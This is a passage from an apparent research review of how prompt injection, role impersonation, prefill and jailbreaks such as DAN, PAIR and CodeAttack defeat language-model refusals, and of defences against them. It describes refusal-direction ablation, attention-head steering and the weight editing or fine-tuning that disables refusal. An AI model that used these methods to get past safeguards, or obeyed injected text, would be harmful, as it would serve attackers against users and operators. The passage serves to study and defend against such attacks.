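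Steering later worked better in the agent setting, again on gpt-oss-20b. The direction was the average difference between the activations of the same command under a user declaration and under a tool declaration. Adding it to commands with a tool declaration raised their success rate from near zero to almost 80 per cent, well above the effect of a random direction. Subtracting it from commands with a user declaration lowered their success rate. This is the strongest evidence yet that an internal state of this kind drives compliance, though the direction may also include other differences between the two declarations.

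Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied a related distinction, between text that the model should carry out and text that it should only process. For example, the same sum can follow "execute this request" or "summarize this note". Their probes for separating the two cases reached an AUROC of 0.92 even when quotation marks were a misleading cue. AUROC is the probability that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

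They then swapped the part of the activation along this role direction between paired prompts. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the swap never changed which tool the model chose, but in layers 18 to 22 it changed 82 to 98 per cent of choices. Both prompts in each pair were ordinary user requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation. The direction therefore probably carries more than role by that depth, which makes the result weaker evidence about authority than it first appears.

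An independent comparison supports the link between role scores and successful attacks, but other signals predicted success better. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to two newer open models. The system score distinguished successful injections from harmless inputs with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for unsuccessful injections. A measure of how far the model's attention shifted from the user's task to the outside text reached 0.95 and 0.89 for successful injections.

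### Labels, fake markers and position

Changing a label can change a model's behaviour a great deal even when the text stays the same, so Ye and colleagues overstate the case when they write that to the model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one". *The Self-Correction Illusion* took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and repeated it, word for word, under different labels. When an arithmetic error appeared only in Llama-3.3-70B's own reasoning, the model never explicitly corrected it. Repeating the error in a tool output raised the correction rate by 3 percentage points, in a user message by 60, and in a memory block in the system message by 87. Each condition had only 30 problems, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. The label may matter more for a bare arithmetic claim because the claim has little style of its own.

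Models also respond to the apparent structure of the conversation. Edelman and colleagues tested attacks that put user-like content and imitation markers inside a tool output. The markers were ordinary text, so a model following the reliable rule would have ignored them. In a simple set of office and household tasks, every model tested carried out the attacker's task more than 95 per cent of the time, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5 per cent of the time. The setup let the attacker insert any text, whereas a real tool might strip out characters that resemble markers.

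They also tested the two cues separately, using misleading content without structure and misleading structure around random text. Each often fooled every model, but some models relied more on content and others more on structure, so style is one of several cues.

Position is another cue. Ye and colleagues found that, in gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input had a system score near 100 per cent, while a genuine system message placed at token 100 scored about 5 per cent. They suggest that the model gives early text the authority of a system message, whatever its label.

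Behaviour in other models doesn't fit this suggestion well. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models with harmless conflicting instructions, such as different ways of capitalising the same field name. A policy at the start of the system message lost most conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen model, even though its position and label both favoured it, but won most of them in the gpt-oss models. In tasks that involved choosing tools or writing files, every model was 6 to 49 percentage points less likely to follow a policy in the real system or developer role than the same text in a user message that described it as the operator's policy. Either these models identify the system role differently from gpt-oss-20b, or they identify it correctly and give it little weight.

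### Training firmer boundaries

Early training on the instruction hierarchy did not make it a security boundary. Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found that the protection had little effect on common prompt injections.

Guo and colleagues later trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks with conflicting instructions. A second model kept rewriting the lower-ranking instruction to make GPT-5-Mini fail, and a short program checked whether each answer obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. Some tasks only looked forbidden, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't earn a high reward by refusing everything.

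The gains extended to attacks and tasks outside the training set. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, though the model still failed about one time in eight. Performance on conflicts between system and developer messages did not change, and the model's win rate in ordinary chat comparisons fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

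Better behaviour doesn't show that a model has become better at identifying roles. Ye and colleagues distinguish role perception from memorising what attacks look like, and expect memorised defences to fail against unfamiliar attacks. Edelman and colleagues found something similar in a small artificial language task, where training a model to ignore misleading content made it more vulnerable to misleading structure. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against content-based attacks, structure-based attacks still worked. Other studies have improved resistance by changing the architecture, for example by adding a role signal to every token, but according to Edelman and colleagues those studies did not test imitation markers.

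Training against forged reasoning may also make a model's written reasoning a poorer guide to what it does. Charles Ye, commenting online as charlescye, suspects that heavy adversarial training teaches models to rely less on their own reasoning. He bases this on anecdotes, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

Defenders can also detect role confusion without fixing it. The software always has a record of a message's true source, so a defender can compare that source with the role that a probe reads from the activations. Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on conversations filled with random tokens, and the probes still separated clean inputs from impersonation attacks almost perfectly. Because the training data contained no attacks, the method doesn't depend on recognising particular ones. But it requires access to the activations, so the company running the model has to apply it.

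### Jailbreaks without impersonation

Ye and colleagues limit their theory to jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted role, and many don't. A user who encodes a harmful request, splits it up or wraps it in a story is still plainly speaking as the user. Edelman and colleagues likewise treat invented scenarios separately, because these try to make the model disregard the hierarchy, whereas impersonation exploits it.

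Impersonating a user also gives the attacker only the authority that users have. A model that refuses to explain bomb-making to its user should also refuse a web page posing as the user. Edelman and colleagues therefore compared some of their attacks with the same requests made by the user. In simulated workplace tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7 per cent of the malicious instructions when they were injected and 28.6 per cent when the user gave them. The similar rates suggest that the impersonation worked almost perfectly, even though the model declined most of the requests.

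Forged reasoning can get past refusals because the model mistakes it for its own, and it trusts its own conclusions more than it trusts any user. Faked earlier turns of a conversation may exploit a similar trust. When a jailbreak doesn't imitate a trusted source, the model must have failed either to recognise the harm or to act on that recognition.

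## Recognising harm and refusing it

A model that fails to recognise the harm in a request can give the same answer as one that recognises it and complies anyway. Since 2024, researchers have therefore searched models' activations for signals of harm and of refusal, and for the point where an attack separates the two.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, started with a subtraction. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions, which chat models usually refuse, and 128 harmless ones, which they usually answer. At one layer and one token position, they averaged the activations over each set and took the difference:

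refusal direction = mean activation on refused prompts − mean activation on answered prompts.

They repeated this for every layer and for each marker token between the user's message and the answer. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

With *r* as the refusal direction scaled to length one, ablation turns an activation *h* into

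*h*′ = *h* − (*r*·*h*)*r*.

If *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (3, 1), then *r*·*h* is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times *r*, or (1.56, 2.08), from *h* leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to *r*. In a real model, the operation removes only one dimension out of thousands.

Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and token in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. They also found that optimised suffixes interfere with this direction.

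An attacker who has the weights can edit them to remove the refusal direction permanently, but this does not always make the model comply. After the edit, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79 per cent of 159 test requests. Llama-2 7B did so for 80 per cent without a system prompt, but for only 23 per cent with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. This suggests that something else in Llama-2 could still produce safe answers.

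### One control, several directions

The removal experiment shows that one direction can control refusal, but other directions might control it too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for them. They looked for directions that would make refusal steadily more likely as more of the direction was added, and whose removal would make the model comply with harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones.

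In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions. If *b*₁ to *bₙ* are the perpendicular edges of a cone, every mixture *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λₙbₙ* with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They then looked for directions that work independently, requiring that removing one leave the other's activity unchanged. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because later layers can mix them, but several directions passed.

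In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds involved harm, such as help with crimes, while others involved questions too incomplete to answer or requests that treated the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

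Steering along any of these directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, with one direction producing moral objections and another a reminder that the model has no body. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob. Their main comparison exaggerates the similarity, because it uses steering strengths at which the models refused nearly everything. At lower strengths, refusals rose somewhat more slowly for the directions unrelated to safety.

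Removing the directions produced larger differences. In Gemma, removing a direction computed from a single category made the model answer at most 14 per cent of the prompts it had refused, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories made it answer 81 per cent. The figures were 39 and 70 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 74 and 87 per cent in Qwen-7B. A single direction is therefore enough to increase refusal, but removing one computed from the wrong examples may do little to stop it.

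A possible explanation comes from sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, with only a few features active at a time. Using them, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and many other features specific to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Different refusal directions would then be different mixtures of features, with some features in common.

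Some of the features that contribute to refusal are backups. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features whose removal turns refusal into compliance. Removing these features produced harmful answers to 33 per cent of 861 harmful prompts in Gemma and 70 per cent in Llama. Before the removal, 1,656 of the 2,538 features in Gemma and 77 of the 110 in Llama had been inactive on the prompts. When the researchers removed only the features that had been active, the number of harmful answers fell from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama.

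Prakash and colleagues infer that some inactive features switch on when others fail. Because of this redundancy, a feature may have a role in refusal even if ablating it doesn't affect refusal. The features are also hard to interpret, since most of their automatic descriptions mention punctuation or programming rather than harm.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts that models refused with harmless prompts that they answered, so their subtraction could have captured the difference in harmfulness or the difference in refusal. The yoga reply is ambiguous in the same way, because Gemma may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or it may have started refusing and then generated a plausible reason.

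Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognising harm from refusing it by studying models' mistakes. They collected harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that models refused. They then tested whether the activations for these instructions were more like those for refused harmful instructions or accepted harmless ones.

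Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations reflected harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal a few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it refused resembled those for other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's message, the activations grouped by whether the model refused. They also noticed that models may stop refusing when these markers are missing, which fits the idea that the refusal forms there.

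Each position gives its own direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse it, so refusal rates alone did not distinguish the two directions.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the usual words of agreement and refusal swap roles. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No".

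The evidence about the harmfulness direction is convincing, because adding it pushed the model towards a word that the model would never use to refuse. The refusal direction has weaker evidence. In the cake example, "No" was the correct answer, but a push towards refusal would also favour that word. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction again produced "No", which was wrong. The direction may therefore promote words that sound like refusal, whatever they mean in context, more than it promotes a decision to decline.

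In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested which signal drives the other. They compared features across seven categories of harm. Features common to all the categories had the most direct effect on refusal, so the researchers treated these as refusal features and the category-specific ones as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Suppressing much larger sets of random features reduced it by 5 and 19 per cent. Recognising harm therefore helps to cause ordinary refusals.

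The two signals may also have partly different origins. OLMo is a family of open models whose developer publishes copies saved at intervals during training. According to an exploratory post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, harmfulness directions taken from copies saved late in pretraining have a modest effect on the finished chat model, and directions from any later stage have a much stronger one. Later training appears to strengthen a distinction that the model had begun to learn from ordinary text.

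### Three attacks, three patterns

Researchers could measure the harm and refusal signals separately to see which one a jailbreak weakens. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, while the harm signal remained strong for some of them. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two signals for each attack in *HARC*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measured how far successful jailbreaks extended along each.

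In Llama's late layers, where the two directions were most distinct, three attacks gave three patterns:

- DAN, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, left the harm signal strong and suppressed the refusal signal.
- PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active.
- CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

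Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Judging by these patterns, DAN looks like a case of the first and CodeAttack of the second, but PAIR fits neither well. Under PAIR, the model complied even though the refusal direction was active, which is a problem for explaining refusal by that direction. In summarising their result, Chua and colleagues sometimes say that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but their own measurements of PAIR contradict this.

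Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, propose how safety signals are lost under PAIR. They point out that a feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other active features suppress it. For example, features for fiction might suppress a feature that would otherwise respond to a dangerous request.

The experiments used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When PAIR turned a refused request into a successful jailbreak, the features rated most important were suppressed two to four times as strongly, and their activation fell by up to 80 per cent. Strengthening the suppressing features while leaving the prompt unchanged also made the models comply more often with related harmful requests. This is better evidence than the correlation with PAIR, because the prompt's wording could not have caused the difference. Switching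 off one feature turned as many as 82.5 per cent of refusals into compliance, although that is the largest effect among 50 candidates in each model and counts only prompts on which the feature was active.

Chua and colleagues also measured the signals during the answer, using new directions computed from the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refusing answers. Once the model was writing, DAN and PAIR answers had strong harm and refusal signals, much like harmful answers produced in other ways. CodeAttack answers moved away from the harmless ones but had weaker signals. The method favours finding strong signals, because the researchers measured each type of attack at the token where its signals peaked. Still, the results suggest a model can represent harm in its own answer and continue writing it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a related gap in prefilled answers, where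 a probe still detected harm with scores of 0.91 to 0.98 while scores for refusal fell to chance.

### Eight attention heads

Directions describe the state of a whole layer. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the components that produce that state. They started from the refusal direction in a middle layer and worked backwards through the weights to calculate how much each earlier attention head contributed to that direction. They then compared these contributions for harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks of the same harmful requests.

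Of 416 attention heads analysed in Llama-3-8B, 21 were active on harmful requests but became less active under attack, and 17 became more active under attack. Another 80 distinguished harmful from harmless requests and changed little under attack. The heads that became less active were mostly in the first four layers, and those that became more active were mostly in the middle layers. Llama-2-7B had a similar division. The words of the jailbreak template caused the drop in activity, whereas the words of the harmful request affected both groups of heads in much the same way.

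Yin and colleagues then imitated the effect of the attack by giving the models plain harmful requests and pushing the outputs of the vulnerable heads away from refusal. Changing eight heads raised attack success from 0 to 95.0 per cent in Llama-3-8B and to 81.6 per cent in Llama-2-7B. Changing all the vulnerable heads raised it to 99.5 and 83.7 per cent. Changing the same number of random heads gave only 4.0 and 10.2 per cent.

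This is strong evidence that suppressing a few heads can disable refusal, but as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that real jailbreaks work mainly through those heads. The control is also lenient, because most random heads contribute little to the refusal direction and suppressing them should have little effect. A stricter test would suppress heads that contribute to refusal but that attacks don't affect. If suppressing eight of those disabled refusal equally well, the experiment would have shown that refusal is fragile, but not which heads attacks exploit.

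The sample is also narrow, because from about 10,000 attack attempts the researchers kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. That left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. The vulnerable heads are therefore those affected by the rare attacks that succeeded on these two models.

### From recognition to refusal in role play

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined the connection between the two signals more closely. They call it the safety relay, the proposed link through which distinguishing harmful from harmless requests leads to a refusal. Their attacks placed requests word for word inside four role-play settings, such as a military intelligence exercise. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form.

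The role-play settings worked on all four models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4 per cent without role play to 0–10.4 per cent with it, depending on the model and the set of requests.

To see what happened to the harm signal, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from that for their harmful partners. If *u* is this difference without role play and *w* is the difference with it, they calculated

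score = (*w*·*u*) / (*u*·*u*).

A score of 1 means that the model's original distinction between harmful and harmless requests has kept its full strength, and 0 means that nothing remains along its original direction. When role play got the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers that introduce the answer. When the model still refused, the score at those markers was 0.26 to 0.30. When role play succeeded, then, most of the distinction was present in the request, but little of it reached the point where the answer began.

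Part of this gap arises because a token in these language models can receive information only from earlier tokens. The role-play prompts put some of their instructions after the request, so those instructions could affect the answer but could not have weakened the signal at the request. Also, in three of the four models, the plain requests came with a system message and the role-play versions did not. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern.

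The interventions give better evidence that the weakened signal matters. Adding back the missing difference at the answer markers restored refusal in up to 100 per cent of cases, and removing the original difference from plain harmful requests stopped up to 96.8 per cent of refusals. Both figures are best cases, and the researchers tested the differences on the same requests they had used to compute them.

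In later experiments on separate requests, Chowdhury and colleagues took the outputs of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B from a prompt without the fictional scenario and inserted them into a prompt with it. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points. The reverse swap raised it by 20.5 points, so these heads account for some of the scenario's effect but probably not all of it.

The relay remains a hypothesis. The researchers showed that activations at the answer markers influence refusal, but they could not trace a route from the harm signal to those activations. Their edits were also not specific to harm. Steering against the scenario's effect increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse almost everything will restore its refusal of harmful requests even if it does not repair the link.

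### Does the harm signal survive every attack?

Yin and colleagues argue that jailbreaks bypass a model's safety signals without erasing them. As evidence, they built a detector that reads the signals that remain in many of the model's components. On SALAD-Bench, a set of adversarial prompts, the detector scored 0.976 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy in Gemma-2B, while the model's own refusals scored 0.270. Chua and colleagues found evidence against this view when they measured CodeAttack, where both signals were nearly absent before the answer began.

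Some of this disagreement comes from what each study measured. Yin and colleagues describe the persistent signals as harmful features, but they identified the heads behind them using the refusal direction. If harm and refusal are separate signals, activity along the refusal direction is poor evidence that the harm signal survived. In measurements by Chua and colleagues, for example, PAIR suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Persistence was also only partial, as attacks in Yin and colleagues' data reduced average activity in the middle layers by about 44 per cent in Llama-2 and 28 per cent in Llama-3.

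The harm signal stayed strongest when the attack left the request in plain words, as with DAN, the role-play settings and prefilled answers, and was weakest when the attack rewrote the request or turned it into code. This would make sense if the signal depends mostly on familiar wording. A rewritten request may also be milder than the original, in which case a weaker signal would be partly correct.

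Rewriting a request does not always remove the harmfulness signal, however. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from this signal in Qwen2 caught 75 per cent of successful jailbreaks that used persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8 per cent. The effect of disguising a request also varies between models. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. In successful jailbreaks of Gemma-2-2B, refusal features were 73 per cent weaker and harm features 49 per cent weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were 40 and 10 per cent weaker.

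The evidence suggests that many, though not all, successful jailbreaks work even though the model registers the harm. A defence that reads this harm signal should work well against attacks that use personas, and much less well against those that use code.

### HARC as a test of its own explanation

Chua and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method, which they also call HARC. If jailbreaks work by separating harm from refusal, then training the model to activate both together should make it harder to suppress one without the other. For a harmful prompt, the method adds the penalty

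max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ),

where *p*ₕ and *p*ᵣ measure how closely the activations align with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is the alignment that training aims for. If *m* were 0.5, a prompt with a harm alignment of 0.6 and a refusal alignment of 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. On harmless prompts, training pushes both signals down. Similar penalties apply during the answer. HARC also trains on ordinary examples of refusal and penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

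If this explanation is right, HARC should help against attacks that leave at least one signal active and do little against attacks that leave neither active. The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The first four rows show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Refusal training | HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B: original | Refusal training | HARC |
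|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Nested stories | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

The prediction held up well. Every attack except CodeAttack succeeded far less often than it had against the original models. The activations also changed as expected. DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards plain harmful requests, while CodeAttack prompts stayed among the harmless ones.

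The comparison with refusal training supports the explanation less, because the results are nearly the reverse of what it predicts. HARC did about as well as refusal training against PAIR, which leaves one signal active, but did better by 16.5 percentage points on both models against CodeAttack, which leaves almost no signal to strengthen. HARC's other advantages may come from its penalty for changing harmless answers, which the refusal training lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strengthening the two signals. PAIR and CodeAttack are also the only attacks for which Chua and colleagues report both the original pattern of signals and the success rate after training.

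HARC blocked most of the attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests than the original models did, so the two directions are useful for defence. But this doesn't prove that HARC's explanation of how the attacks worked is correct. Training Llama on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without using the directions, reduced average attack success to 6.7 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for HARC. However, that training also made the model refuse almost half of the harmless requests in XSTest.

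Researchers could test the explanation more directly by training one model to activate harm and refusal together and another to activate two unrelated directions, keeping everything else the same. They could also let attackers design prompts against the trained model, which Chua and colleagues did not do. If a successful attack had to suppress both the harm and refusal signals, that would be good evidence that HARC had closed the gap Chua and colleagues describe.

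An attacker with access to the weights can also easily undo HARC by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. This doesn't count against the explanation, because an account of prompt attacks can be correct without providing a defence against retraining.

### From open models to frontier systems

Most of the detailed findings come from models of about 8 billion parameters, but some hold in larger open models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues applied HARC to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, and found that harm and refusal were most clearly separate at similar relative depths in the small and large Llama models. In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC reduced the success rate of CodeAttack from 68.8 to 24.2 per cent, a much larger drop than in the 8-billion-parameter model. Perhaps the larger model represents more of the harm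 hidden in code, and HARC could then strengthen that representation.

Findings about particular components are less likely to carry over to larger models. Yin and colleagues could do only a preliminary analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model because too few attacks on it succeeded. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of that size, in which refusal might rely on more backup mechanisms and the directions might act less like a single control.

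Many frontier systems also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, whereas most of these experiments measured the few tokens before an immediate reply. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, ran their main tests on Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off. A model that reasons first has many more tokens in which to recognise harm and switch to refusing, but also more in which to reason its way into complying. The markers at the end of the prompt may matter much less in such a model. Outside researchers can't check this on the leading commercial models, because reading and editing activations requires access that the developers rarely give.

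## How text already in the context leads a model to comply

Once a model starts its answer, its own words become part of the input for every later token. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a request *x* is therefore a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The probability of each token after the first depends on how the answer began, and a model that has started to comply tends to keep complying. A prefill exploits this because the attacker writes the opening of the answer and the model continues from there.

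### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. They also put phrases like these at the start of answers from base models, which have had pretraining but no safety training. The base version of Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions without an added opening, and to 2.1 per cent with the most effective one. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4 and 1.0 per cent. Less effective openings left rates of 3 to 16 per cent. Base models can evidently continue a refusal, so safety training could produce safe answers just by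 making refusal openings more likely.

To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, along harmful answers that another model had written. The divergence at position *k* is

*Dₖ* = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, *p*(*v*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to *v* as the next token, and *q*(*v*) is the base model's probability. Both models see the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the same harmful answer. The divergence is zero if they make identical predictions. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

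As an invented example, suppose every answer begins with either "Yes" or "Sorry". The base model says "Yes" 80 per cent of the time and the safety-trained model 1 per cent. After "Yes", the two models behave identically and give the harmful answer 90 per cent of the time. The divergence at the first token is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.80), or about 1.54, and it is zero at every token after "Yes". In an ordinary test, the base model gives the harmful answer 72 per cent of the time and the safety-trained model only 0.9 per cent. But if an attacker supplies the "Yes", the safety-trained model gives the harmful answer 90 per cent of the time, the same rate as the base model.

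Real models are less extreme. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42 per cent of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57 per cent of the time when given the first 40. The base model's rate without a prefill was 69 per cent, so safety training had lost most of its effect, though perhaps not all.

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards on its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

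### Inside a prefilled answer

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that a probe still detects harm after a prefill, and also examined why the model complies anyway. Prefilling a short agreeable opening in Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 3 per cent.

The probe reads the last token of the prompt, which nothing in the answer can affect, so its result is less surprising than it looks. The harm signal had some influence when the attack was weak. With a prefill that committed it less firmly to answering, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered the other 29, and the harm score predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72.

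*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* then tested whether the model keeps complying because its new tokens attend to the prefill. Blocking that attention early in the answer raised refusals from 3 to 24 per cent and lowered the share of answers with harmful content from 51 to 18 per cent. Refusals stayed low after blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt (1 per cent) or blocking attention to the prefill later in the answer (4 per cent).

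The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B has no safety training for a prefill to defeat, yet in the same test, blocking early attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent, while the matched control left it at 64. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, blocking reduced it from 68 to 30 per cent. The prefill therefore seems to work mainly through the ordinary process of continuing text, without any special effect on safety mechanisms. Safety training does affect what happens when that process is disrupted, because the chat model then shifted much more probability to refusal words than the base model did.

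These experiments also refine the idea that safety depends on the first few tokens. Adding the harm direction back over the prefill and the first seven or so generated tokens restored refusal in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when it was added only at the onset and 6 per cent when it was added over the second half of the stretch studied, even at double strength. Agreement alone is also not enough to produce harm. When the prefill was an agreement to write a poem instead, the model produced no harmful instructions, though it rarely refused.

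Blocking attention left most of the compliance in place, partly because the method could not affect the first generated token. The main experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The prefill was less effective on the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which still refused 24 per cent of requests, and blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals.

### Continuation heads and safety heads

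Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, explain a similar attack as competition between parts of the model. The attack moves a cue to continue from inside the user's message to after it, which made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B much more likely to comply.

They looked for the attention heads responsible by swapping the output of one head at a time between a refused prompt and its jailbroken version. (The paper probably misstates the direction of the swap, because heads that do nothing would rank highest under its definition of the score.) They then set the output of each top-ranked head to zero during attacks. If this raised the attacks' success rate, they called the head a safety head, and if it lowered the rate, a continuation head.

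As expected, amplifying the safety heads and amplifying the continuation heads had opposite effects. Without amplification, the attack on Llama-2 succeeded on 16.0 per cent of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five reduced this to 4.4 per cent, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2 per cent.

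The safety heads function differently in Llama-2 and Qwen. Deng and colleagues adapted the test in which a model is asked whether a request is harmful and answers yes with a word of acceptance. Removing the safety heads from Llama-2 reduced its detection of harmful requests from 89.0 to 51.5 per cent, so these heads help it recognise harm. Removing them from Qwen left detection at 97.1 per cent, but amplifying them fivefold reduced it to 44.6 per cent. In Qwen, the heads seem to promote refusal even when refusal is the wrong answer.

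*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* removed each attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and no removal made the model refuse fewer plain harmful requests. This result may not conflict with the findings above. The model refused all of those requests to begin with, perhaps strongly enough that losing any one head made no difference. Deng and colleagues changed heads during an attack, when many answers could have been close to the line between refusing and complying.

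The two explanations are also compatible, because the continuation heads could be among the components that ordinary text continuation depends on. Deng and colleagues tested only chat models, so their results don't show whether these heads have the same function in a base model. If removing the heads from a base model also reduced harmful continuations, the conflict would be between general language modelling and the refusal learned in safety training. That would fit the prefill results, in which the base model also depended on the opening and only the chat model reverted strongly to refusal.

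### Many-shot jailbreaking

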